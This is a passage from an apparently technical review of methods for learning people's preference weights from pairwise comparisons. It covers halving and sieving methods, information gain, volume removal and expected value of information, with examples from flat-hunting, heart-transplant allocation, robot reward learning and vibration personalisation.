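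Zilberstein and colleagues also construct options to fit a chosen cut, but they use the analytic centre and ask one question at a time. They start from an option whose scores are proportional to the weights at the centre, then move a short distance from it in two opposite directions to get two new options. They choose the directions so that these options have equal utility at the centre and the cut runs across the direction of greatest uncertainty. With the centre at w = 0.79, their formula produces one flat that scores 0.92 for commute and 0.40 for rent, and another that scores 0.99 and 0.11. A person who prefers the second has w above 0.79. The method is usually fast, but it can stall before the version space is small in every direction, and it has no guaranteed limit on the number of questions.

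### Binary search along each axis

The method of Ge and colleagues, which halves the range along one direction after another, does have such a limit. For m weights that sum to one, it uses m − 1 fixed, perpendicular axes. Along the first axis, the system finds the lowest and highest values still possible and asks a question whose answer rules out the values on one side of the midpoint. It repeats this until the remaining range is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) wide, then moves to the next axis.

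At the end, the true weights lie in a box whose sides are no longer than this width. The distance from the centre of a box to its corner is half the diagonal, which is at most

½ · √(m − 1) · 2ε/√(m − 1) = ε

so the centre of the box is within ε of the true weights. Each axis needs about log(√m/ε) halvings, and there are m − 1 axes, which gives a total of O(m·log(√m/ε)) questions. (The O means "at most a constant multiple of", for large problems.) If the system can construct the required options only approximately, each question still removes at least two fifths of the width, and only the constant changes.

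For six weights and an error of 0.05, each side of the box must be at most 0.045 long. No side starts longer than √2, so five halvings along each of the five axes are enough, or 25 questions in all. Wei and colleagues' method also makes perpendicular cuts, but its guarantee is 165 questions because they measure progress with a new ball in each round, whereas halving every side of a box on fixed axes halves its diagonal.

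The weakness of this method is that it never rechecks earlier answers. Suppose the true weight is 0.3, and the person wrongly answers that it is above 0.5. All later questions concern values between 0.5 and 1. The person truthfully answers "below" every time, and the search closes in on 0.5. These answers never contradict one another, so the system has no sign of the error.

### Ruling out options without asking about them

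The order of a few options can imply a lot about the rest, and Cohen-Addad and colleagues use this to search a long list for the person's favourite. Suppose the person prefers A to C and C to B. Then the score differences A − C = (0.4, −0.6) and C − B = (0.6, −0.4) both have positive utility, and so does any sum of positive multiples of them.

Suppose a new flat G scores 0.8 for commute and 0.2 for rent. The difference A − G is (0.2, −0.2), which equals 0.2 times the first difference plus 0.2 times the second. The person must therefore prefer A to G, and the system can delete G without asking. The system keeps flat D, which scores 0.8 on both, because no such sum gives A − D = (0.2, −0.8).

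How well this works depends on the conic dimension of the list. Take a sequence of options in which the preceding ones, even fully sorted, never reveal how the next one compares with the first. The conic dimension k is the length of the longest such sequence. The search, which Cohen-Addad and colleagues call iterative sieving, runs in rounds:

1. Draw about 2k options at random from those that remain.
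2. Ask the person enough comparisons to sort them, which takes on the order of k·log k.
3. Delete every option that this order proves to be worse than the best one drawn.

On average, each round deletes at least half of the list. We can show this by going through all N remaining options from the person's favourite downwards. We call an option unresolved if we cannot deduce from the drawn options above it that it is worse than the best one drawn. Each unresolved option in the draw extends a sequence of the kind that defines the conic dimension, and such a sequence has at most k members. Since each option has a probability of 2k/N of being drawn, the expected number of unresolved options is at most k divided by 2k/N, which is N/2.

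The whole search therefore takes on the order of k·log k·log N comparisons. For bundles of n items, k is at most on the order of n·log n, no matter how many bundles are available, which is why about n² comparisons are enough to find the best of a million bundles.

### A hybrid of cuts and sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues turned sieving into a method for learning weights. They consider only options whose squared scores add up to one. Among these, a person's favourite has scores proportional to their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For a flat-hunter with w = 0.79, the favourite scores 0.97 for commute and 0.26 for rent. The method spreads a fine grid of candidates over these options. For six weights and an error of 0.05, the grid has millions of points.

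For d weights, sieving this grid takes an expected number of questions of at most

O(d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)))

This is more than the square of the theoretical minimum, which is of the order of d·log(1/ε), so sieving from scratch can take a long time. The hybrid first asks up to 30 questions with analytic-centre cuts and stops if the version space is already small enough. If not, it picks the grid point closest to the current centre as the provisional favourite and deletes every candidate that no remaining weights would rank above it. It then starts sieving, using the earlier cuts to delete further candidates in each round. These extra deletions require no questions, so the expected number of questions is at most the bound for sieving plus 30. If all answers are correct, the final estimate is within ε of the true weights, with both scaled to length one.

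Nowak's bound, the volume argument and the guarantees for perpendicular cuts, binary search along each axis, sieving and the hybrid all assume exact answers, so these limits on the number of questions do not hold if any answer is wrong. Both Nowak and Ge et al. give versions of binary search that allow for random errors, but these need more questions.

Analytic-centre cuts can tolerate small errors. If the person never prefers an option that is worse by more than a margin δ, the system can move each cut back by δ. This keeps the true weights inside the version space, and the final size of the version space still limits the error. Sieving is more fragile because each deletion relies on a sum of several comparisons with multipliers, which can magnify small errors. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore allow only deletions whose multipliers add up to at most 4. With a margin of 0.01, a deleted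 candidate can be better than the provisional favourite by at most 0.04 plus a small tolerance. This restriction reduces the number of deletions, and their bound on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### Simulations with and without errors

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people with six weights. For each target error, they ran every method on the same 20 random weight vectors, with a budget of 250 questions.

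With exact answers, random questions did not reach the target within the budget. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions when the target was small, and analytic-centre cuts needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than either, and fewer than minimax regret, which looks for the option with the smallest worst-case loss. It needed about as many as binary search along each axis, but binary search has a much better guarantee.

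The hybrid's advantage appeared when some answers were wrong. The simulated person added a random number between −δ and δ to the difference in utility before answering, so it could answer wrongly only when the two options' utilities were within δ of each other. Wrong answers affected binary search along each axis the most, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. Even so, a target error of 0.05 was unattainable when δ was large. At δ = 0.1, Zilberstein and colleagues report an error below 0.35 for the hybrid. An error of 0.35 means the estimated weights point about 20 degrees away from the true ones.

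Errors limit any method of this kind. In the hybrid's first phase, for example, the two options shown are at most 0.3 apart and have equal utility at the current centre. For the real person, their utilities differ by at most 0.3 times the distance between the true weights and the centre. Once that distance is below a third, the difference is below δ = 0.1 and any answer may be wrong. At a distance of 0.05, the difference is at most 0.015. As halving brings the centre closer to the true weights, the options become closer in utility, and people make the most mistakes on such questions.

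### Learning values for heart transplants

The heart-transplant study tested the hybrid on real people. Each question showed participants two sets of results that a national allocation system might achieve, described by six measures. Participants could choose either one or answer "too close to call". In one example, the second option offered 0.7 more life years per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but 95 fewer transplants a year for patients in their first year of waiting and 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities.

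Zilberstein and colleagues recruited participants from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 who finished had doctorates. Another 22 people started but gave up, and the researchers excluded them. The average of 40 questions covers only the 54% who finished, and they may have answered more carefully than the others would have.

The researchers followed each interview with ten test questions. They counted an answer as correct if the chosen option was better according to the learned weights, or worse by no more than a stated tolerance.

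| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The figures in the lower rows are higher partly because the test is easier. The 93.6% in the last row counts either choice as correct when the learned utilities of the two options are within 0.1 of each other. Without that allowance, the weights predicted 80% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The error of 0.05 therefore describes the precision of the weights only if participants answered according to a linear utility function, with errors within the permitted margin, and many did not answer that consistently.

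The weights look plausible. Life years gained per donor heart had the largest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list with 0.28. The transplant rate within a year averaged 0.12, the rates for biologically and socio-economically disadvantaged patients 0.10 and 0.09, and the distance hearts travel 0.04. People disagreed considerably, and the weight on survival on the waiting list had a standard deviation of 0.20.

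Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 weight vectors and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. In a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. Life years gained per heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities rose from 58.8% to 66.2%, but the average distance a heart travelled also rose, from 610 to 731 miles. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years reached 92%, so most of the improvement over the current rules did not require knowing the other five weights.

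## Information gain as a criterion for the next question

Halving methods ignore the chance that the person answers wrongly. In the flat-hunting example, a 10% error rate cut the information in an answer to "A or B?" from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. A system that maximises information gain calculates this quantity for every available question and asks the one with the highest value. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their information in 1956. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) provides a practical version for pairwise comparisons.

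### Two forms of the same quantity

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior:

information gain = H(w) − average over answers of H(w | answer)

Here H is the entropy in bits. Using this form directly is slow, because the system must update the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question and then measure the entropy of the result. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. It can be written as

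P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all combinations of w and answer, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes the expected fall in the entropy of w, and the right side becomes

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if w were known, and it comes only from the person's errors. Statisticians call their difference the mutual information between the answer and w, because the answer reveals as much about w as w reveals about the answer.

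For the flats, with w equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the two terms are as follows (in bits).

| Question | Response model | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if w were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A or C? | no errors | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| A or B? | 10% errors | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| A or C? | 10% errors | 0.981 | 0.469 | 0.512 |
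| A or B? | logistic, γ = 5 | 1 | 0.461 | 0.539 |
| A or C? | logistic, γ = 5 | 0.979 | 0.730 | 0.249 |
| J or L? | logistic, γ = 5 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

Without errors, "A or C?" scores slightly below "A or B?" because the person says A with probability 0.4, and a 40–60 split is a little more predictable than an even one. A constant error rate takes the same 0.469 bits from both questions and leaves their order unchanged. Under logistic noise, "A or C?" carries less than half as much information as "A or B?" because the utilities of A and C are often close, so the person often errs.

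The last row compares two new flats, J, which scores 0.55 for commute and 0.45 for rent, and L, which has these scores reversed. A person with w above 0.5 prefers J, so this question divides the weights exactly as "A or B?" does. But the two flats are almost the same, so someone with w = 0.9 picks the worse one 40% of the time, compared with 2% for "A or B?". The answer therefore gives almost no information.

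Information gain is therefore high for questions that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the system cannot predict. A question with an obvious answer also scores close to zero, because the first term is small. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

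"Easy" here means only that the response model predicts few errors. Flats A and B have very different utilities for most people, yet a person may still find it unpleasant to weigh the whole difference in commute against the whole difference in rent. Bıyık and colleagues suggest subtracting a separate penalty from the information gain, for example one that is smaller for pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

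### Unpredictable answers and split votes

If answers contain no errors, the second term is zero and the most informative question is the one that splits the probability most evenly. Several other rules lead to the same question in that case, so they are easy to confuse with information gain, but they lead to different questions when some questions are harder to answer than others.

One such rule is to ask the question with the least predictable answer, using only the first term. This works under constant noise, but under logistic noise "J or L?" gets the same top score as "A or B?". Houlsby and colleagues found that this rule did badly on an artificial dataset with a cluster of noisy points. It did about as well as information gain on many real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained few errors.

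Another rule uses an ensemble, a collection of different utility functions that all fit the answers reasonably well. Each function ranks one option above the other, and the system asks the question on which the rankings are most evenly split. But the split doesn't show how much the options differ in utility. About half the functions would rank J higher and half would rank L higher, even though each predicts that the person will find the choice nearly impossible.

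In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared all three rules for neural networks that learn a utility function from comparisons of simulated robot movements. Over 12 tasks with 60 questions each, information gain did best, followed by disagreement and then the least predictable answer. But information gain beat random questions by a statistically significant margin with only three of the five ways they tried of representing the network's uncertainty, and with none of them when the answers came from a crowd of human annotators. They think this is probably because the annotators' preferences differed from one another, while their methods were designed to learn one person's.

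### Why volume removal can favour identical options

Volume removal extends halving to noisy answers. After an answer, the system multiplies the probability of each w by the probability that a person with that w would have given this answer, but doesn't rescale the results. Their sum is less than one, and the difference is the volume the answer removed. The system asks the question with the largest expected removal.

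Bıyık and colleagues proved that a system can maximise this quantity by offering the same option several times. Suppose the system expects the person to choose option i, out of k options, with probability pᵢ. That answer leaves a total of pᵢ and so removes 1 − pᵢ. The expected removal is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If k probabilities sum to one, their squares sum to at least 1/k, with equality only when all the probabilities are equal. No question can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/k. A person shown k identical options picks each with probability 1/k, whatever their utility function, so this pointless question reaches the maximum.

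A question has zero information gain if its k answers are equally likely whatever the person's preferences w are. The system's uncertainty about the answer is log₂ k bits whether or not it knows w, and information gain is the difference between those two uncertainties. Since information gain is never negative, no question can score lower.

With two options, the expected removal is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first. This depends only on how predictable the answer is, so volume removal ranks questions in the same order as a rule that prefers the least predictable answer. Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier robot experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisation software usually stopped at a question that scored higher than its immediate neighbours, and such questions were often more informative than the highest-scoring question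 overall.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot's arm reaching past obstacles. Each question showed two movements. A movement's utility was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the other car. For each task, the researchers simulated 100 people, each with a random set of weights. The system chose its questions from 500,000 candidates.

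Information gain brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones with fewer questions in all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. Allowing the answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because questions with identical options then no longer scored highest, but information gain still learned faster. However, the simulated people's errors followed the same response model that the system used to choose questions, so these tests could not show what happens when that model is wrong.

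The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which encouraged them to answer consistently. In each task they answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule a question came from. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs among these questions.

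At the end of each simulation, participants watched two movements, each optimised for the weights learned with one of the two rules. On average, they preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05). The study did not test random questions, so it shows an advantage only over the other rule, which has a known flaw.

A later experiment, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), did include random questions for comparison. Ten people taught a Fetch robot a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn which shots that person preferred. After 15 questions chosen by information gain, the robot predicted 74% of answers to new random questions, compared with 62% after 15 random questions. People rated its best shot 6.9 on a nine-point scale after the information-gain questions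 and 5.1 after the random ones. The accuracy figures are based on only five test questions per person.

### Computing information gain

The system can estimate both terms from a sample of the posterior:

1. Draw M values of w from the posterior.
2. For a candidate question, calculate the probability of each answer for each value of w.
3. Average these probabilities over the sample and take the entropy of the result. This is the first term.
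4. Calculate the entropy of the answer separately for each value of w and average these entropies. This is the second term, to be subtracted from the first.

For the question "A or B?" under logistic noise with γ = 5, the four sampled values 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 give probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98 that the person says A. These probabilities average 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Their individual entropies are 0.13, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.13 bits, which average 0.33, so the estimated information gain is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 bits. The exact value is 0.54 bits, so four samples are too few. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 in their simulations.

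The same sample can be used for every candidate question. With 500,000 pairs and two possible answers to each, the original form of information gain would require a million posterior updates before each question, while the two-term form needs only the update made after the previous answer. Computing the two-term form takes time proportional to the number of candidates, samples and attributes. Canal and colleagues still considered this too slow for precise estimates over a large pool, and devised a faster approximation.

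For neural networks, drawing the sample itself takes a lot of computing time. The fastest of the five methods that Zhou and Biyik tested took 12 minutes to learn and the slowest took 13 hours.

The golf robot used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar utilities. It can represent preferences that no linear function fits, such as a liking for shots of medium speed. Under this model, the system's belief about the difference in utility between two options is approximately a normal distribution, with some mean m and variance v. Suppose the person's errors also come from a normal distribution, and we choose the scale of utility so that its variance is 1. Houlsby and colleagues then derive a formula that needs no samples:

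information gain ≈ h(Φ(m/√(v + 1))) − (C/√(v + C²)) · exp(−m²/(2(v + C²)))

Here h(p) is the entropy of an answer with probability p, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and C² is π·ln 2/2, or about 1.09. If two options look equally good on current evidence, m is 0 and the gain depends only on v, rising from 0.28 bits at v = 1 to 0.67 bits at v = 9. For two identical options, v is 0 and so is the gain.

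The formula is very accurate if the belief is normal, but approximating the belief can cause larger errors. In a test on a cancer classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues used a quick method called the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the peak of the posterior. The question it selected carried about 41% less information than the best one. With a slower method, expectation propagation, the selected question carried about 7% less. Bıyık and colleagues used the Laplace approximation for the golf robot because it is faster.

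A robot that starts with a misleading belief has to use its early questions to correct it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that first watches a person demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee. If the person paid little attention to how close the cup came to other people, the robot may draw confident but wrong conclusions about that distance. Their system detects neglected features and resets its belief about them to complete uncertainty, so information gain then favours questions about them. In simulations with few questions, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%.

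### Learning which vibrations people like

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) used information gain to personalise the vibrations of an Xbox controller. Four numbers described each vibration: intensity, the balance between the controller's two motors, pulse frequency, and the share of each cycle during which the motors run. Thirteen people each compared 40 pairs of three-second vibrations, choosing the one they preferred in each pair and rating their confidence from 1 to 5.

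The system modelled utility with a Gaussian process and gave less weight to answers with low confidence. Since it couldn't know a person's confidence before asking, it assumed a fixed level of noise when calculating information gain.

The 40 comparisons took 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average. Participants rated the workload 3.7 out of 20 and their satisfaction with the recommended vibration 6.5 out of 7. The system also correctly predicted 48 of the 52 answers (92.3%) to four further questions per person, though these answers were fairly easy to predict. Three of the four questions compared the predicted favourite with a vibration that the model rated as mediocre or worst, and one of these was a repeat with the positions swapped. The fourth compared two vibrations with a large predicted difference in utility.

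Participants then tuned the controller by hand to create their ideal vibration. On average, the utility function learned from a participant's forty answers ranked this favourite above 81% of all possible vibrations, so it was a useful but coarse estimate of their taste. Zhang and colleagues did not test another way of choosing questions, so the results do not show how much information gain contributed.

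### Information that changes no decision

If the person answers "A" to "A or C?" without error, that settles which of the three flats is best. Asking next whether w is above 0.8 would halve the remaining range and so yield one bit of information. But neither answer could change the recommendation, so the question's expected value of information, which counts only improvements in the recommendation, would be zero.

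Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe three situations in which maximising information gain wastes questions. Many different weights may lead to the same best option. Some weights may matter only for a few unusual options, yet learning them counts as much as learning the others. The system may also ask its questions in one setting, such as a simulator, but use the answers in another, where different features vary. In their alternative, the designer defines when two utility functions agree, for example when they rank the relevant options in the same order. The system then asks the question expected to make two functions drawn from the posterior agree most. In their experiments, this improved the learning of utility functions for use in a new setting by up to 85%.

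*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a similar objection for systems that make predictions. Maximizing information gain reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters without regard to which predictions matter, so it may do little to improve those predictions.

Choosing questions without regard to the decision can also be an advantage. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the designer may not know the eventual task, or may want one model to serve several. For the vibrations, Zhang and colleagues argue that knowing someone's general taste lets a designer find a good alternative without asking more questions if a phone or car cannot produce their favourite vibration.

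When the decision is known in advance, questions targeted at that decision can do better. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) studied how to learn clinicians' preferences between possible outcomes for patients with Parkinson's disease, where a drug may reduce tremor but cause hallucinations. They still measured information in bits, but counted only information about which of two treatments is better for the patients. In a partly simulated test with 13 clinical outcomes, this criterion estimated the treatments' effects more accurately and led to better treatment choices than existing criteria with the same number of questions.

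## Value of information and questions that improve the decision

Giordani and colleagues counted only the information that helps to choose between treatments, but they measured it in bits. A bit counts the same whether the two treatments differ greatly or hardly at all. The expected value of information (EVOI) instead measures how much asking a question is expected to raise the utility of the final recommendation. Chajewska and colleagues used EVOI to choose their questions about prenatal testing.

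### Calculating the value of a question

The system works through each possible answer, updates its belief, and finds the option it would then recommend. It averages the expected utilities of these recommendations and subtracts what it could achieve without asking:

EVOI = Σ P(answer) · (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now)

For the flats, w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the system asks nothing, it recommends C, which is worth 0.60. If it asks "A or C?", the person says A with probability 0.4, in which case the average w is 0.8, so A is worth 0.8. If the person says C, the average w is 0.3, and the best recommendation is B, which is worth 0.7 even though the question did not mention it. The expected utility after the question is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74.

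| Question | Errors | Expected utility afterwards | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.60 | – |
| A or B? | none | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| A or C? | none | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| A or B? | 10% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A, B or C? | none | 0.76 | 0.16 |

The last row is a ceiling. A system that knew w exactly would always recommend the person's favourite, which is worth 0.76 on average, so no number of questions about these flats can be worth more than 0.16 in total. "A or B?" alone achieves 0.15 of that. If the person says A, the follow-up "A or C?" is worth only 0.01. A designer who puts the cost of a question above 0.01 would therefore stop after one. (Stopping as soon as no single question is worth its cost can be premature, because two questions may change the recommendation together when neither would alone.)

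Information gain also ranks "A or B?" slightly above "A or C?". The two criteria disagree when the available flats change. Suppose B and C are no longer available, and the person can choose only between A and a new flat K, which scores 0.9 for both commute and rent and so is worth 0.9 to everybody. The system can still ask about B as a hypothetical flat. The answer to "A or B?" gives one bit of information, but even if the person says A, A is worth only 0.75 on average. The system still recommends K, so the question's EVOI is zero. The answer to "A or K?" gives only 0.469 bits, because the person will probably say K. But with probability 0.1 the person says A, which is then worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.9 for K, so the EVOI is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

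### The best shortlist is also the best question

Shopping sites often show a few products and let the customer pick one. The list can serve both as a recommendation, based on what has already been learned about the customer's preferences, and as a question that reveals more about them. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that if people always pick their favourite, the best list of k options to recommend is also a choice query of k options with the highest possible EVOI.

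The proof compares two values of a list of options. The shortlist value is the expected utility of the option the person picks from the list. The question value is the expected utility of the option the system recommends after seeing that pick, when it may recommend any option, including one not on the list.

1. The question value of a list is at least its shortlist value. After seeing the pick, the system can always recommend the option that the person picked, and sometimes it can do better.
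2. Take any list S, and form a new list S′ from the options that the system would recommend after each possible answer to S. The shortlist value of S′ is at least the question value of S. When the system asks S, the person ends up with one member of S′, determined by their answer. When they see S′ itself, they pick the member they like best, which is at least as good whatever their utility function.
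3. Let S* be the list with the highest shortlist value. For any other list S, the question value of S is at most the shortlist value of S′ (step 2), which is at most the shortlist value of S*, which is at most the question value of S* (step 1). So no question is better than S*.

The flats confirm this. The table also includes J and L, the two nearly identical flats from the section on information gain.

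| Pair | Shortlist value | Question value | Recommended after each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.75 | 0.75 | A, B |
| A, C | 0.68 | 0.74 | A, B |
| B, C | 0.68 | 0.74 | B, A |
| J, L | 0.525 | 0.75 | A, B |

A and B are the best pair both as a question and as a shortlist. The converse of the theorem is false, since "J or L?" is just as good a question as "A or B?" when answers contain no errors, but J and L make a poor shortlist. It also follows that invented options are never needed for the best single question, because step 2 turns any question that includes a nonexistent flat into one about real flats that is at least as good. This helps in practice because behavioural researchers often criticise hypothetical questions.

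The best shortlist usually differs from the list of options with the highest individual scores. C has the highest expected utility of the three flats, but the best pair leaves it out. In an example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from earlier work, half of laptop customers care only about processor speed and the other half only about battery life. Two moderate laptops have the highest expected utilities, 0.55 each, but a customer choosing between them gets only 0.6, compared with 1.0 when choosing between the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life. Viappiani and Boutilier also prove a version of the theorem for worst-case loss.

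### What remains true when people make mistakes

Under constant noise the theorem still holds, but for lists of at most k options. Each extra option gives the person another chance to pick the wrong one, so a longer list can be worse, which cannot happen with error-free answers. If the person picks each inferior flat with probability 0.1, the pair A and B is worth 0.70 and the list of all three flats is worth 0.69. The best list of up to three flats is then a pair, both as a recommendation and as a question.

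Under logistic noise the best shortlist is only a nearly optimal question. Suppose two options differ in utility by z. The person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)), so the expected loss from mistakes is

z / (1 + e^(γz))

As the difference z grows, mistakes become rarer but each one loses more. The average loss is greatest, at 0.279/γ, when z is 1.279/γ and the person errs about 22% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the question value of the best shortlist is lower than that of the best question by at most this amount for pairs, or 0.463/γ for lists of three. With γ = 5, the limit for pairs is 0.056. The actual loss from mistakes in choosing between A and B is 0.031, which reduces their shortlist value from 0.75 to 0.72.

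Whether this guarantee is useful depends on how noisy the answers are. In another of their examples, with five options, the best shortlist is also the best question when γ is 10. When γ is 1, the EVOI is 0.020 for the best question and 0.005 for the best shortlist used as a question. The permitted loss of 0.279 is more than ten times the value of the best question, so the theorem gives no assurance in that case.

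Questions that looked equally good can also differ in value once answers are noisy. Under logistic noise with γ = 5, answering J to "J or L?" raises the expected utility of A only from 0.50 to 0.54. The system still recommends C, with an expected utility of 0.60, whichever answer it gets, so the question's EVOI falls from 0.15 to zero. The EVOI of "A or B?" is still 0.12.

### Choosing pairs by the expected utility of the better option

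In some problems the options are settings of continuous controls, and the system has no list to search. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, proposed a rule for this case. It scores a set of q options by the expected utility of the best one:

score = E[max(u(x₁), …, u(x_q))]

This is the shortlist value for a person who makes no mistakes, and by the theorem, the highest-scoring set is the best next question for such a person. Astudillo and colleagues use the same score when answers are noisy, whereas Viappiani and Boutilier would account for the person's errors in the score. Under logistic noise, the loss is again limited. For pairs, the expected utility after the chosen question is at most 0.279/γ below what the best question could achieve with a person who never erred.

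The score above is easier to compute than EVOI because it does not require a search for the best recommendation after every possible answer to every candidate question. When the belief is a Gaussian process and the question asks the person to compare two options, the score has an exact formula. If both options have expected utility m and the system's belief about the difference between their utilities has standard deviation s, the score is about m + 0.4s. The rule therefore favours pairs of options that both look good and whose order is uncertain.

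Astudillo and colleagues also prove that the expected loss of the final recommendation is o(1/n), so it falls faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. They assume that there are finitely many options, that every question compares two of them, and that no two have the same utility. Each answer must also be correct with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the options are in utility. Constant noise meets this last condition, but logistic noise meets it only if any two options differ in utility by at least some minimum amount, and the proof then also needs an upper limit on the differences.

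The proof uses the entropy of the person's ranking of the options. If the current recommendation may well be wrong, some other option has a reasonable chance of being better, and the rule selects a pair whose order is uncertain. Each answer lowers the expected entropy by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial entropy, so the sum of these probabilities over all questions is finite. Since more answers never raise the expected loss, it must fall faster than 1/n.

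However, the fixed multiple can be very small. Suppose there are 100 options, all rankings are equally likely at first, 90% of answers are correct, and the largest difference in utility is ten times the smallest. The constants in the proof allow the recommendation to be wrong after about 490,000 of the questions. The theorem shows the method cannot get stuck forever, but it gives no useful limit for an interview of 20 questions.

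### Why expected improvement can get stuck

Expected improvement is a popular rule in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where the system measures the utility of an option directly, with some error. Other researchers had adapted it to comparisons. It scores a pair by how far the better option is expected to exceed the incumbent, which is the best option that the system has already asked about, and counts any shortfall as zero:

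score = E[max(0, max(u(x₁), u(x₂)) − I)]

Here I is the expected utility of the incumbent. Measuring a well-known incumbent again is wasteful if the system can measure utilities directly, but if it receives only comparisons, comparing a new option with the incumbent is the main way to find out whether the new option is better. The score assigns no value to the incumbent, so the rule tends to leave it out.

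Astudillo and colleagues prove with four options that this can go on forever. Their numbers fit the following story. A person's current flat is worth 0, and they have already compared it with a worse one. Two flats are available in a new building. With probability 0.3 the building suits the person, and one of its flats is worth 1 and the other 0.5. With probability 0.7 it doesn't, and one is worth −0.5 and the other −1. Each new flat is equally likely to be the better of the two.

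| Question | Expected improvement | Expected utility of the better option |
|---|---|---|
| new flat or other new flat? | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| current flat or new flat? | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Expected improvement selects the comparison between the two new flats. The answer suggests which of them is better, but each answer is just as likely if the building suits the person as if it doesn't, so the chance that it does stays at 0.3. The rule keeps selecting this question, so the system always recommends staying put and its expected loss remains 0.3. The rule of Astudillo and colleagues also counts the bad outcomes, so it immediately compares a new flat with the current one.

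This failure took time to appear in their experiments. They tested six problems with four to seven adjustable settings, including the design of a car cab, a choice of sushi and an animation meant to look like fire. They simulated the answers with logistic noise, using a model fitted to 100 comparisons by real people for the animation. After some random questions, each method selected 150 more. When each question offered two options, the new rule did best on every problem except the car cab. Expected improvement usually came second and kept pace early on, but later it tended to stall. When they started with a good option that had already been compared with many others, expected improvement made little further progress, while the new rule continued to improve.

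Another competing method, which maximised information gain about which option is best, also did worse than the new rule and took 13 to 25 seconds to choose each question, compared with 7 to 12. Questions with four options reduced the loss faster than questions with two, and going from four to six helped less. The simulated people followed the same response model however many options they saw, so the experiments did not account for any extra effort or carelessness that longer lists might cause.

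### Calculating the value of a noisy answer exactly

Researchers in Bayesian optimisation call EVOI the knowledge gradient. For comparisons with noisy answers, they had relied on approximations such as the rule above, because a normal distribution is no longer normal after an answer. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact formula for pairs.

They assume that the belief is a Gaussian process and that the person's errors come from a normal distribution with variance 1. An answer of x₁ over x₂ then means that u(x₁) − u(x₂) plus a random error is positive. The utility of any other option x and this noisy difference have a joint normal distribution, and statisticians already know the average of one normal variable when another is positive. After this answer, the expected utility of x is

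μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov[u(x), u(x₁) − u(x₂)] / √(v + 1)

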